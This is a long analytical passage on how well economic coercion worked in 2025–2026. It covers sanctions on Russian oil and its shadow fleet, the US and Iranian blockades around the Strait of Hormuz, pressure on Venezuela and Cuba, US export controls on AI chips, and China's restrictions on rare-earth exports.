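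Satellite radar can detect activity in a port whether or not ships are transmitting their positions. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung 2025) compares radar images of 23 Russian ports with a transponder-based record of their trade. The gap between the two records was steady for three years before the invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, the transponder record fell by almost half at Baltic and Black Sea ports, while radar detected about as much activity as before. At Pacific ports the two records kept moving together. Jung reads this as consistent with dark shipping but does not estimate how much oil was shipped this way.

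False positions are another problem. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the tracks of more than 367,000 vessels between November 2024 and February 2025 for impossible movements, such as jumps of many kilometres or voyages across dry land. They matched ships that behaved oddly on their own with American, European and British sanctions lists, and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned ships that had probably falsified their own position. The lower figure includes only ships with at least half an hour of mostly impossible positions, while the upper one includes any ship with a single impossible point. In either case, another ship may have been using the sanctioned ship's identity.

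Outside interference with satellite navigation caused most of the false positions that Raymaker and colleagues found. It shifted the reported positions of many ships at once, most of all in the Black Sea, where it affected between 902 and 2,297 vessels, including a cruise ship. This slightly weakens the usual reading of Jung's result, because interference rather than concealment may explain some of the activity missing from the transponder record at Black Sea ports.

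### Black knights

The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions* (2015), divides third-party "sanctions busters" by motive. Most seek profit from trade, and Early found that many of these are the sanctioning country's own allies, whose companies are well placed to take over the lost trade and whose governments do not expect severe punishment. A few governments subsidise the target for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did with Cuba. This is rarer because it costs them money, but it can sustain a target for decades.

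Russia's main oil customers mostly have commercial motives. Turkey is a NATO member and India an American partner, and both bought Russian oil because it was cheap. Commercial black knights like these restore the target's sales but keep part of the value through a discount, which tends to shrink when more buyers compete. Turkey's purchases helped Russia narrow the discount in 2023, whereas Iran had hardly any customers outside China.

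China also has a political interest in Russia's survival, but its companies have been careful too. When the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, in October 2025, the state-owned Sinopec and PetroChina stopped buying from them directly, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's flagship oil price drops as buyers retreat ahead of US sanctions*. India's five largest refiners refused cargoes due after 21 November, when the sanctions took effect. Russian shipments to India fell by 57% that month, though tankers without a declared destination may account for some of the drop.

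New middlemen soon appeared. Rosneft and Lukoil had handled over half of Russia's seaborne crude, but by December their share had fallen to 19% and newly prominent traders handled 29%, according to the KSE Institute. By August 2026 China was buying 62% more Russian crude by sea than a year earlier. Egypt, where traders reload cargoes for other destinations, received 935,000 barrels a day.

### Enforcement against ships, ports and refiners

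Sender governments have a reason to tolerate the shadow fleet. In a model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, tougher European sanctions make Russia send its oil to China, which lowers the price there and leaves the world price almost unchanged. Western consumers benefit from this, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that the benefit may explain why governments have not enforced the sanctions more vigorously.

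Enforcement became stricter from 2025. The EU's list of ships that may not use its ports or services grew from 79 in December 2024 (EU Reporter, *EU adopts 15th sanctions package against Russia for its continued illegal war*, 2024) to 673 in July 2026. Many listed ships kept working, and in August 2026 sanctioned tankers still moved 52% of Russia's seaborne oil, by CREA's count. US listings were far more effective, and only about 15% of the tankers on the US list kept loading in Russia in late 2025. Buyers and ports in Asia can ignore a European ban on services they don't use, but they fear losing access to dollars.

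The EU also targeted refiners. From January 2026 it banned fuel that refiners elsewhere had made from Russian crude, and India's Reliance stopped importing Russian crude at its export refinery before the ban began. Yet 20 shipments from refineries that process Russian crude reached EU ports in August. In July, according to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), the EU had banned dealings with more Russian ports and extended this kind of ban to refineries that process Russian oil. It applied the ban to one refinery, at Kulevi in Georgia, but gave it six months to find other oil.

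Governments no longer agree on the price cap for Russian oil. By February 2026 the EU and Britain had lowered it to $44.10 a barrel, Japan and Canada applied $47.60, and the United States kept $60. The EU's formula would have raised its cap after war in the Gulf pushed up oil prices, so in July the EU froze the cap for a year. New Vision's *EU locks in oil price cap in new round of Russia sanctions* (2026) reports that Greece held up the agreement until one of its shipping companies got an exemption to carry Russian gas. In April the EU had created the legal basis for a full ban on maritime services for Russian oil, a plan it had dropped in 2022, but it will impose the ban only together with the G7.

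The pressure was greatest in the winter of 2025–26. Russia's income from fossil fuels fell to €489 million a day in November, its lowest since the invasion (Raghunandan and Katinas, 2025, *November 2025 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*). From early December to February, Urals crude mostly sold for less than $40 a barrel. Then the Gulf war began. In July 2026 Russia earned €683 million a day from fossil fuels. On 2 September Urals sold for $75.63, although its discount to Brent, at $22.86, was far wider than a year earlier.

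### Russia's war policy

The sanctions had not changed Russia's war policy by July 2026, when the European Commission said its objective was still to bring Russia to "meaningful negotiations". The Commission also said that Russia had used up more than two-thirds of the liquid assets in its sovereign wealth fund and that the Russian economy had shrunk by 0.2% in the first quarter. The Commission is judging its own policy, but the shrinking fund is good evidence that the war has become harder to pay for. In Pape's terms, making a war harder to pay for is economic warfare rather than coercion.

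The loss on crude is also small compared with what is at stake for Russia. It is $48 million a day, or about $18 billion a year, which is less than 1% of Russia's GDP. The successful sanctions in Hufbauer's data cost their targets 3.3% on average. Other sanctions add to Russia's losses, but President Putin has accepted far greater losses of life and money to continue the war. He can also reasonably doubt that the pressure will last. By autumn 2026, the United States had waived some of its oil sanctions during the worldwide shortage.

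Ukraine has also attacked Russia's oil industry, and by the end of October 2025 its drones had shut about 20% of Russia's refining capacity. The attacks at first raised Russia's crude exports, because it sent abroad the crude it could not refine. In August 2026 Russia had to import fuel from South Korea and buy back petrol that Indian refiners had made from Russian crude. Its crude exports fell by 36.6% in October, according to S&P Global's *Global oil flow tracker* (2026). Tighter sanctions are an unlikely cause, because the American waiver was in force at the time.

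## The two blockades at the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Even at the height of American sanctions in 2019 and 2020, some Iranian crude left the Persian Gulf every month. In the summer of 2026 the US Navy stopped almost all of it. Meanwhile, Iran was attacking its neighbours' ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Gulf by sea. Each side was trying to coerce the other by cutting off its trade.

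| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, which starts to close the strait |
| 20 March | Washington waives its sanctions on Iranian oil for a month |
| 8 April | Two-week ceasefire |
| 13 April | The United States begins to blockade Iranian ports |
| 17–18 June | The two presidents sign a memorandum, and the United States suspends the blockade |
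| 8 July | The truce breaks down after Iran attacks several ships |
| 14 July | The United States resumes the blockade |
| 8 November | The United States sets up a task force against Iran's land and Caspian routes |

In early December the American blockade and the Iranian attacks were both continuing, and the two governments were not holding direct talks.

### Iran's closure of the strait

Before the war, ships carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through the strait, along with a fifth of the world's LNG. Tanker traffic fell almost to zero within days of the first air strikes. Brent crude passed $100 a barrel on 8 March and peaked at $126.

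Iran made exceptions from the start. PBS reported in March that about 90 ships had crossed, including two Indian gas carriers that passed after the Indian and Iranian governments talked. Iran also let through some ships from China, Pakistan and Malaysia, and charged others up to $2 million each. By mid-April, according to S&P Global, tankers were using a corridor near the Iranian coast and arranging their passage with Iranian officials. Iran could therefore reward a friendly country with supplies, which the Arab producers had hardly been able to do in 1973, though every importer still paid the world price.

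Iran's own oil exports rose to 1.84 million barrels a day in March, from an average of 1.68 million in 2025, according to RTÉ. The American waiver of 20 March made this oil legal to buy, a small concession that Iran won in three weeks. Washington wanted more oil on the market and let the waiver lapse after a month, but it would hardly have issued one without the closure.

Some oil then began to get out despite the closure. Fortune (2026) reported in August that tankers were leaving the Gulf with their tracking signals off, transferring their oil to other ships off Oman and going back for more. Iran's neighbours were copying the methods Iran had used to evade sanctions. The US Navy cleared mines, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also had pipelines to ports outside the strait.

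The shipping-data firm Kpler estimates that Middle Eastern oil exports averaged more than 24 million barrels a day in the week to 18 October, above the pre-war 23.3 million. About 14 million of that, or 82% of the strait's pre-war flow, still used the strait, including transfers just outside it. Another firm, Vortexa, leaves out Iran and some gas products, and it put exports for most of November at 83% of the pre-war level (gCaptain, *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November*, 2026). Both firms may revise their figures because so many tankers now hide their movements. LNG exports have recovered much less than oil because Qatar can ship LNG only through the strait.

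Oil exports recovered while the attacks worsened. At least 19 crude tankers came under attack in October and 18 in November, and the International Maritime Organization has confirmed 26 deaths since February. Iran can still make the strait dangerous and expensive to use, but it can no longer close the strait to its neighbours' oil.

Iran wanted an end to the attacks on it, the end of sanctions, payment for war damage and the withdrawal of American forces from the region around it. It has obtained a month's waiver, some tolls and the short-lived relief in the June memorandum, but the sanctions, the blockade and the American forces remain. Iran also did President Trump considerable political harm. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that after the Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance wrote, "The reason we lost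 is the war". Trump has since called new strikes on Iran "quite unlikely". Fear of another price shock is probably one reason, but most Gulf governments also opposed more bombing.

### The American blockade of Iranian ports

The blockade that began in April was incomplete from the start. US Central Command, which runs it, had turned back 94 vessels by 22 May. But at least 34 Iran-linked tankers and gas carriers got past the blockade in little more than a week, according to Vortexa figures that gCaptain reported in April. One very large tanker stayed close to the Pakistani and Indian coasts until it reached the Strait of Malacca.

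Even so, Iran's main oil terminal, Kharg Island, stood empty for several weeks, and Iran had to cut production. The Pentagon estimated that Iran had lost $4.8 billion by 1 May, when 31 tankers with 53 million barrels were stuck in the Gulf. That is about $91 a barrel, so the estimate seems to be the value of the stranded oil, which Iran still owned. In the 26 days between the blockades, Iran exported at least 57 million barrels, some of it on tankers that the first blockade had trapped, according to Transport Topics' *Iran shipped 57M barrels of crude oil between U.S. blockades*. Those exports were worth about $4.5 billion at the Brent price of 13 July, so the first blockade delayed much of Iran's income rather than destroying it.

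The blockade that began on 14 July has been far tighter. Ghaddar, Tunagur and Harvey (2026), in *Blockade succeeds where sanctions failed as Iran oil exports stall*, found that no crude had passed from the Gulf to China, Iran's only major customer, in the seven weeks since then. Tankers that had already delivered their oil could not get back to Iran, and 27 of them were waiting off Sri Lanka. By 10 October the Americans had diverted 135 vessels. MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September* (2026) reports that satellite images from 18 September to 1 November showed no tankers with their transponders off at Kharg's loading terminals.

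Iran could keep selling the oil it already had at sea beyond the blockade. According to Vortexa, that stock fell from about 99 million barrels at the end of July to 65 million on 26 August, a drop of 1.3 million a day. At that rate it would have run out in mid-October, and it was almost gone by the end of that month. Iran has therefore felt the full loss of its crude sales for only about two months, so the blockade has been a shorter test than its dates suggest.

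Iran still exports other products. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran evades Hormuz blockade exporting oil over land, sea* cites a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that Iran has exported more than 180 cargoes of bottled gas, refined products, bitumen and petrochemicals during the blockade, worth about $1 billion. Ships unloaded over a third of them in the UAE, although Iran had fired missiles at it earlier in the year. Matthew Levitt, a former US Treasury official, said that Gulf states crack down on Iran's banks in public but do Iran favours in private because they are "desperate for stability". Other cargoes went to Pakistan and to a Yemeni port held by the Iran-allied Houthis. Iran also sends oil by truck to Iraq and by ship across the Caspian to Russia.

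These routes replace very little of the lost crude. Central Command says it has stopped Iran from exporting over $33 billion of oil, which seems high for the second blockade alone. At its average 2025 export rate and about $98 a barrel (roughly the Brent price in early September), Iran would have exported $23 billion of oil in 140 days. The $1 billion that got out by sea is about 4% of even that lower figure. Nobody has published a reliable total for the land and Caspian routes, but trucks are slow and expensive. *Trump swung between war and diplomacy* (Ravid, 2026) reports that the new task force, Iron Gate, mainly targets weapons and technology on those routes.

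Ordinary Iranians are suffering badly, and the International Monetary Fund estimates inflation at nearly 70% this year. The July blockade did not cause all of this, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Iran Deal* already gave almost the same figure in June. War damage and years of sanctions had caused much of the harm before then.

Iran has conceded nothing since July. It has kept its 60%-enriched uranium, and inspectors still cannot visit the bombed nuclear sites. In the autumn, Vance wrote to Tehran to propose direct talks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the letter positive but saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". The head of Iran's security council called the letter a sign of Iran's strength and victory.

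Iran's crude exports were worth roughly a tenth of its GDP in 2025, and very little crude now gets out, so this is unusually close to the perfect cutoff in the numerical example at the start. That cutoff failed if the rulers were sheltered from its effects or doubted the promise of relief, and both seem true of Iran's rulers. Experts quoted by Fortune in August doubted that the suffering of ordinary citizens would make a repressive government give way, and thought it could hold out for longer than American voters would tolerate high petrol prices.

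Relief is even more doubtful. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told other G7 foreign ministers in November that the pressure had no end date and was making it harder for Iran to pay armed groups or rebuild its military. He was describing what Pape calls economic warfare. The same day he told reporters that "Eventually you have to eat", which is an argument for coercion. Two days later Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal at all. These statements give Iranian leaders little reason to think that a concession would end the blockade. Qatar's prime minister, who is mediating, has proposed China and European countries as guarantors because Tehran suspects that Trump would break an agreement within months.

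Iran may also fight rather than yield or endure. Japan's leaders faced a similar choice in 1941. According to Ravid, Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has ordered an end to the state of "no war, no deal". Civilian officials took this as permission to negotiate, but the Revolutionary Guards could take it as permission to attack more ships.

### Who conceded in June

The memorandum of 17 June is the only agreement that either blockade helped to produce. It left much to a final deal, which the two governments gave themselves 60 days to negotiate (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026).

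| | United States | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Start lifting the blockade, allow Iranian oil sales, impose no new sanctions | Start reopening the strait, free of charge for 60 days only, and keep its nuclear programme as it was |
| In a final deal | End all sanctions, plan at least $300 billion of reconstruction with regional partners, withdraw nearby forces | Dilute its enriched uranium at the least, and settle the question of enrichment |

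Most of the immediate steps cancel out, because each government was giving back something it had taken since February. The exceptions are an American concession on oil sales and an Iranian promise not to expand a damaged nuclear programme. The United States had wanted Iran to give up its enriched uranium and stop enriching for 20 years, while Iran would reportedly accept a halt of no more than ten. The memorandum contains no such halt or limits on Iran's missiles. Iran accepted that it would have to dilute its uranium, but only under a procedure still to be negotiated. Trump called the accord a "really good deal for Iran", according to The Irish Times' *Does Trump have a Plan C for Iran?* (2026).

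It is hard to credit the American blockade with reopening the strait. Iran had agreed to reopen it in the ceasefire of 8 April, after more than five weeks of bombing and before the blockade began, though it kept restricting traffic. On 17 April it announced that the strait was open to commercial ships during a truce in Lebanon. It reversed this the next day because the United States would not lift the blockade, so for a time the blockade gave Iran a reason to keep the strait closed.

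The blockade probably made Iran more eager to sign the agreement in June. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, said afterwards that the country had been unable to export any oil under the blockade. This was false, but he had to defend the agreement at home and evidently thought that citing lost oil sales would help. Pape would still not credit the blockade, because fear of more bombing explains what Iran agreed to at least as well.

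The American concession is simpler to explain, because Iran could not bomb the United States. It could keep petrol expensive in an election year, and oil fell to its lowest price in three months when the two sides announced the deal. Iran's closure of the strait therefore meets Pape's test of causes better than the American blockade does, but it does less well on his requirement that the concession be significant, because the relief lasted less than four weeks.

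Israel, which had not signed the memorandum, kept bombing southern Lebanon. On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again, and blamed Israel's actions. A week later a US-led naval centre announced a wider shipping route near Oman, away from Iran's coast. If ships could use that route safely, Iran would lose its main means of pressure before a final deal, which may be why it attacked several vessels on 6 and 7 July. When Trump restored the blockade, he also demanded 20% of the value of all other cargo passing through the strait, far more than Iran had charged.

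### The predictions of April

The most specific forecast in April was wrong. An analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran, warned that Iran would run out of storage and might permanently damage its oil wells if the blockade lasted beyond 26 April. The blockade lasted until 18 June, and Iran then exported 2.2 million barrels a day. In late October, MarineLink reported that empty Iranian tankers inside the Gulf could still hold nearly 24 million barrels.

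Good Authority's argument that any concessions could be expected early has held up better. Iran signed after nine weeks of the first blockade but has offered nothing in nearly five months of the second, even though the second is much tighter. Good Authority also listed Iran's land neighbours and the Caspian among Iran's options, but they have been poor substitutes for its blockaded sea routes.

Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute predicted that Iran could not sustain the blockade and would probably escalate. Iran has sustained the blockade so far, but it has also escalated. Its army had threatened that no port in the Gulf would be safe if Iran's own ports were not. Iranian attacks have since reached record levels, but they have not stopped neighbouring countries' oil from reaching the market.

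### Venezuela and Cuba

The United States had blockaded Venezuela's oil shortly before the war with Iran. On 16 December 2025 Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned tankers sailing to or from the country, and American forces seized several ships. Oil exports fell by about half that month. Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, offered to talk but did not resign. On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured him.

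Maduro's removal was brute force, so it isn't evidence of what the blockade would have achieved. What followed looks more like coercion. Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over a largely intact government, and the United States kept control of the country's oil exports. Within a month she had let Washington sell Venezuelan oil, freed some political prisoners and opened the oil industry further to private companies. These were real concessions, but she made them after seeing what had happened to her predecessor, so Pape would attribute them to the threat of force.

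Cuba is a better test of economic pressure, at least in the first months. It had relied on Venezuelan oil, which stopped after the raid on Caracas. On 29 January Trump threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil, and Mexico, Cuba's other main supplier, halted shipments. Cuba's own wells meet less than half its needs, and its power stations were already failing. By mid-March President Miguel Díaz-Canel said no fuel had arrived for three months. He confirmed talks with Washington, and the government promised to free 51 prisoners but kept one-party rule. Later that month the United States let a Russian tanker deliver oil. Cuba had offered a limited concession without being attacked, though its leaders had also seen the raid on Caracas.

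## AI chips and rare earths, 2010–2026

The United States restricts China's supply of advanced AI chips mainly through export licences, whereas it needed a fleet to stop Iran's oil. China can restrict rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers need for magnets, lasers and screens, in much the same way. Neither country can quickly replace what the other supplies, and in 2025 each used that dependence against the other.

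Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. China has never been able to buy one of these machines. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

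Rare earths are not especially rare, but they are chemically so alike that a refinery needs hundreds of stages to separate them. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The most important product is a small, very strong magnet of neodymium, iron and boron. Manufacturers add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnet keeps its strength in a hot motor or missile.

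The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Trade and finance run through networks, many of which come to rely on a few hubs because sharing them is cheaper. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, whereas the Arab oil producers of 1973 had no such hub from which to cut off their targets.

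### The American chip controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned sales to China of chips that exceeded certain limits on speed and on how fast they exchange data with one another. It also restricted sales of the machines used to make such chips, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. The American ban also covers chips that foreign companies such as TSMC make with American technology. As Washington changed the limits over time, Nvidia designed weaker chips that just met them.

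| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Ban on Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best AI chips |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had made for China |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20, a still weaker chip |
| May 2025 | Washington drops a plan to license AI chips worldwide |
| July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, and China then restricts imports of it |
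| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to sales of the H200, a better chip than the H100 |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad |

The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power that the most advanced AI models require. Since this is mostly a strategic embargo rather than coercion, the proper measure is how much slower Chinese AI has developed than it would have without the controls, rather than Chinese concessions. Nobody can observe this slowdown directly.

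### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies bought what they could while it was legal. Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress, put Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion in the year to October 2023, when the H800 was still allowed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models startled American investors in January 2025, said it had trained them on H800s. Allen noted that a company with smuggled H100s would have good reason not to admit it. Chinese chipmakers also stocked up on machines, and in early 2024 China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales.

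Chip smuggling appears to have far exceeded early forecasts. In October 2023 the think tank CNAS expected that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips into China a year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the middle estimate, these chips supplied about a tenth of the training capacity that China acquired that year. Smugglers bought chips through shell companies and labelled the boxes as tea or toys.

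Cases discovered later were even larger. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The group combined an estimate based on chips that went missing outside China with another based on sellers inside it. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

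Two alleged schemes account for nearly 90% of the chips in the first kind of evidence. American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that passed it on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026), added trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips had reached China through Malaysia.

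Smuggled chips may cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so for buyers who can find them, the ban works like a tariff of 50 to 100%. The equivalent tariff on goods smuggled across Napoleon's frontier in 1809 was about 30%.

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could also legally rent one in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department's export control bureau moved to close this gap in November (BIS, 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply AI chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100 chips, far fewer than a leading developer uses. Exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally require a licence too. Data centres that already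 rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the effect won't be clear until 2027.

Domestic chips are the main long-term substitute. Huawei designs the leading ones and SMIC manufactures them. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 units of its best chip in 2026. Planned output is weak evidence of actual output, especially when each chip also needs advanced memory that the United States restricts. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable AI models with known hardware, all developed entirely in China by 2025, had been trained on Chinese chips.

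### The gap between Chinese and American models

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, in data through early 2026.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best US and Chinese models 2.7% apart in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A month later, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

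These figures conflict less than they appear to. When several models score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of 3% can represent many months of work. And if the gap can shrink by a third in one month, its size depends heavily on who released a model that month. The estimates in months are more useful for judging a policy meant to gain time.

Supporters of the controls can point to how little computing power China has. Epoch AI's figures imply that it held only about 8% of the world's total at the end of 2025, smuggled chips included. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and not money. Nvidia's sales are also telling. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that the company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, a design from 2022, in a single quarter of 2026.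 Chinese buyers would hardly have paid that for an old foreign chip if Huawei could supply enough good ones. (Nvidia stopped these shipments in November, while the US Treasury secretary was asking who at the company had overseen compliance with export rules.)

Critics reply that scarcity forces China to become more efficient and guarantees its chipmakers customers. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese developers taking a leaner approach than American ones, and Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) expect American pressure to speed up the shift to domestic chips. Beijing's conduct also supports the critics, since it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed the chip again, much as Germany taxed imported petrol in the 1930s to protect its synthetic fuel. But China set up a national fund for its chip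 industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so the controls sped up a policy that already existed.

The controls have probably delayed China by some months and cost it a good deal of money. The length of the delay is uncertain because Epoch AI's comparison starts after the controls did, and some of the lag would exist anyway. Ahmed also blames the lag on a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets a developer get some of the benefit of a rival's chips without importing any, so a chip ban alone cannot stop it.

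### How long a shortage of computing power lasts

A shortage of chips matters less for a fixed task if AI keeps getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling 13-fold a year. If a developer has only 1/k of the resources that some capability requires today, it can afford that capability after

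t = ln k / ln 13 years

For a tenfold shortage this is 2.30 / 2.56, or 0.90 years, which is about 11 months.

The rival also needs fewer resources over time to reach a given capability. If it keeps ten times the target's resources, all else equal, it stays about 11 months ahead for as long as the shortage lasts. A chip embargo can therefore keep the target behind indefinitely, even though it can delay any particular capability only briefly. If resources were the only difference between the two countries, a seven-month lag would mean that the rival had about 4.5 times the target's resources.

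Eleven months is probably too short, because the estimate covers the cost of running a model but not the cost of training it. Part of the fall in cost also comes from newer chips, which China cannot freely buy. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate much more text while they reason.

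| Shortage | Catch-up time at Roodman and Bye's rate | Catch-up time at Zhu's quality-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 38 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 76 months |

Roodman and Bye looked for the least compute needed to reach a fixed score, which is closer to what a developer short of chips would do. But Zhu's result is a reason not to treat the 13-fold figure as a law, since it depends so much on what one measures.

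### China's rare-earth stop to Japan in 2010

In September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. The Chinese government denied imposing an embargo. Japan released the captain within days.

The release came much too soon for any factory to have run short. China had also cut off high-level contacts and detained four Japanese citizens, so fear of a wider dispute explains the release at least as well. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later argued from Japanese port records that rare earth imports had not clearly fallen. China had already reduced its export quotas for every country that July, which did much to push prices up roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

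Japan treated the episode as a warning. Its manufacturers learned to use less dysprosium in each magnet, and in 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner. Japan got around 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and about 60% a decade later. In *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), Eugene Gholz concluded that markets had quickly weakened China's power, partly because Chinese producers smuggled rare earths past their own government's quotas. But prices collapsed after 2011, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Most other countries kept buying from China.

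### The controls of 2025 and the truce

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced large new tariffs, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May. The two governments cut their tariffs that month but soon accused each other of breaking their agreement. Washington restricted exports of chip-design software, then lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to approve magnet licences faster. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked that month's decision on the H20 to the magnet deal.

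In late September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China answered on 9 October with much wider controls, which added five more rare earths and, for the first time, covered products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long applied the same principle to chips.

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the blacklist rule for a year, halved a 20% tariff tied to the drug fentanyl, and suspended port fees on Chinese ships. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the April licence requirements. It also promised to buy soybeans and said it would act against fentanyl ingredients.

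Pape would class most of this as a commercial dispute. American tariffs were also raising prices at home, and farmers wanted their Chinese customers back, so rare earths do not explain every term of the agreement. The clearest concession is the blacklist rule, a security measure that Washington gave up six weeks after introducing it. In exchange, China suspended controls it had announced during those six weeks.

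Several things made China's pressure work quickly:

- Factories held small stocks of magnets and had almost no other source of the heavier rare earths. The United States imports only about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals a year, but a missing magnet can stop an assembly line that makes cars worth far more. Olson's argument that no good is indispensable holds over years better than over weeks.
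- The loss fell on carmakers and defence companies, which could take their complaints straight to the White House.
- China asked for the reversal of recent measures, which cost Washington less than abandoning a long-held aim.
- Relief was believable, because China could approve licences company by company and stop again if Washington broke the deal. Applicants also had to explain how they would use the material, which told Beijing who was most exposed.

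The pressure was cheap for China too, since it earns only a few billion dollars a year from these exports.

China's one-year suspension of its new rare earth controls was due to end on 10 November 2026. The day before, China extended it to 10 January 2027 as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Both governments formalised the extension, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Later in November, China also extended its suspension of limits on exports of other minerals to the United States, such as gallium and germanium, until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)).

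Between those two Chinese announcements, the United States issued its rule on rented chips. China's control of rare earths had led the United States to roll back some recent measures but did not deter this new one, and Beijing did not respond by ending either suspension. China has also had less success with a demand that touched on sovereignty. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with military uses to Japan's armed forces, after the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had suggested that Japan might fight if China attacked Taiwan. Takaichi had not withdrawn the remark when voters re-elected her government with a large majority in February.

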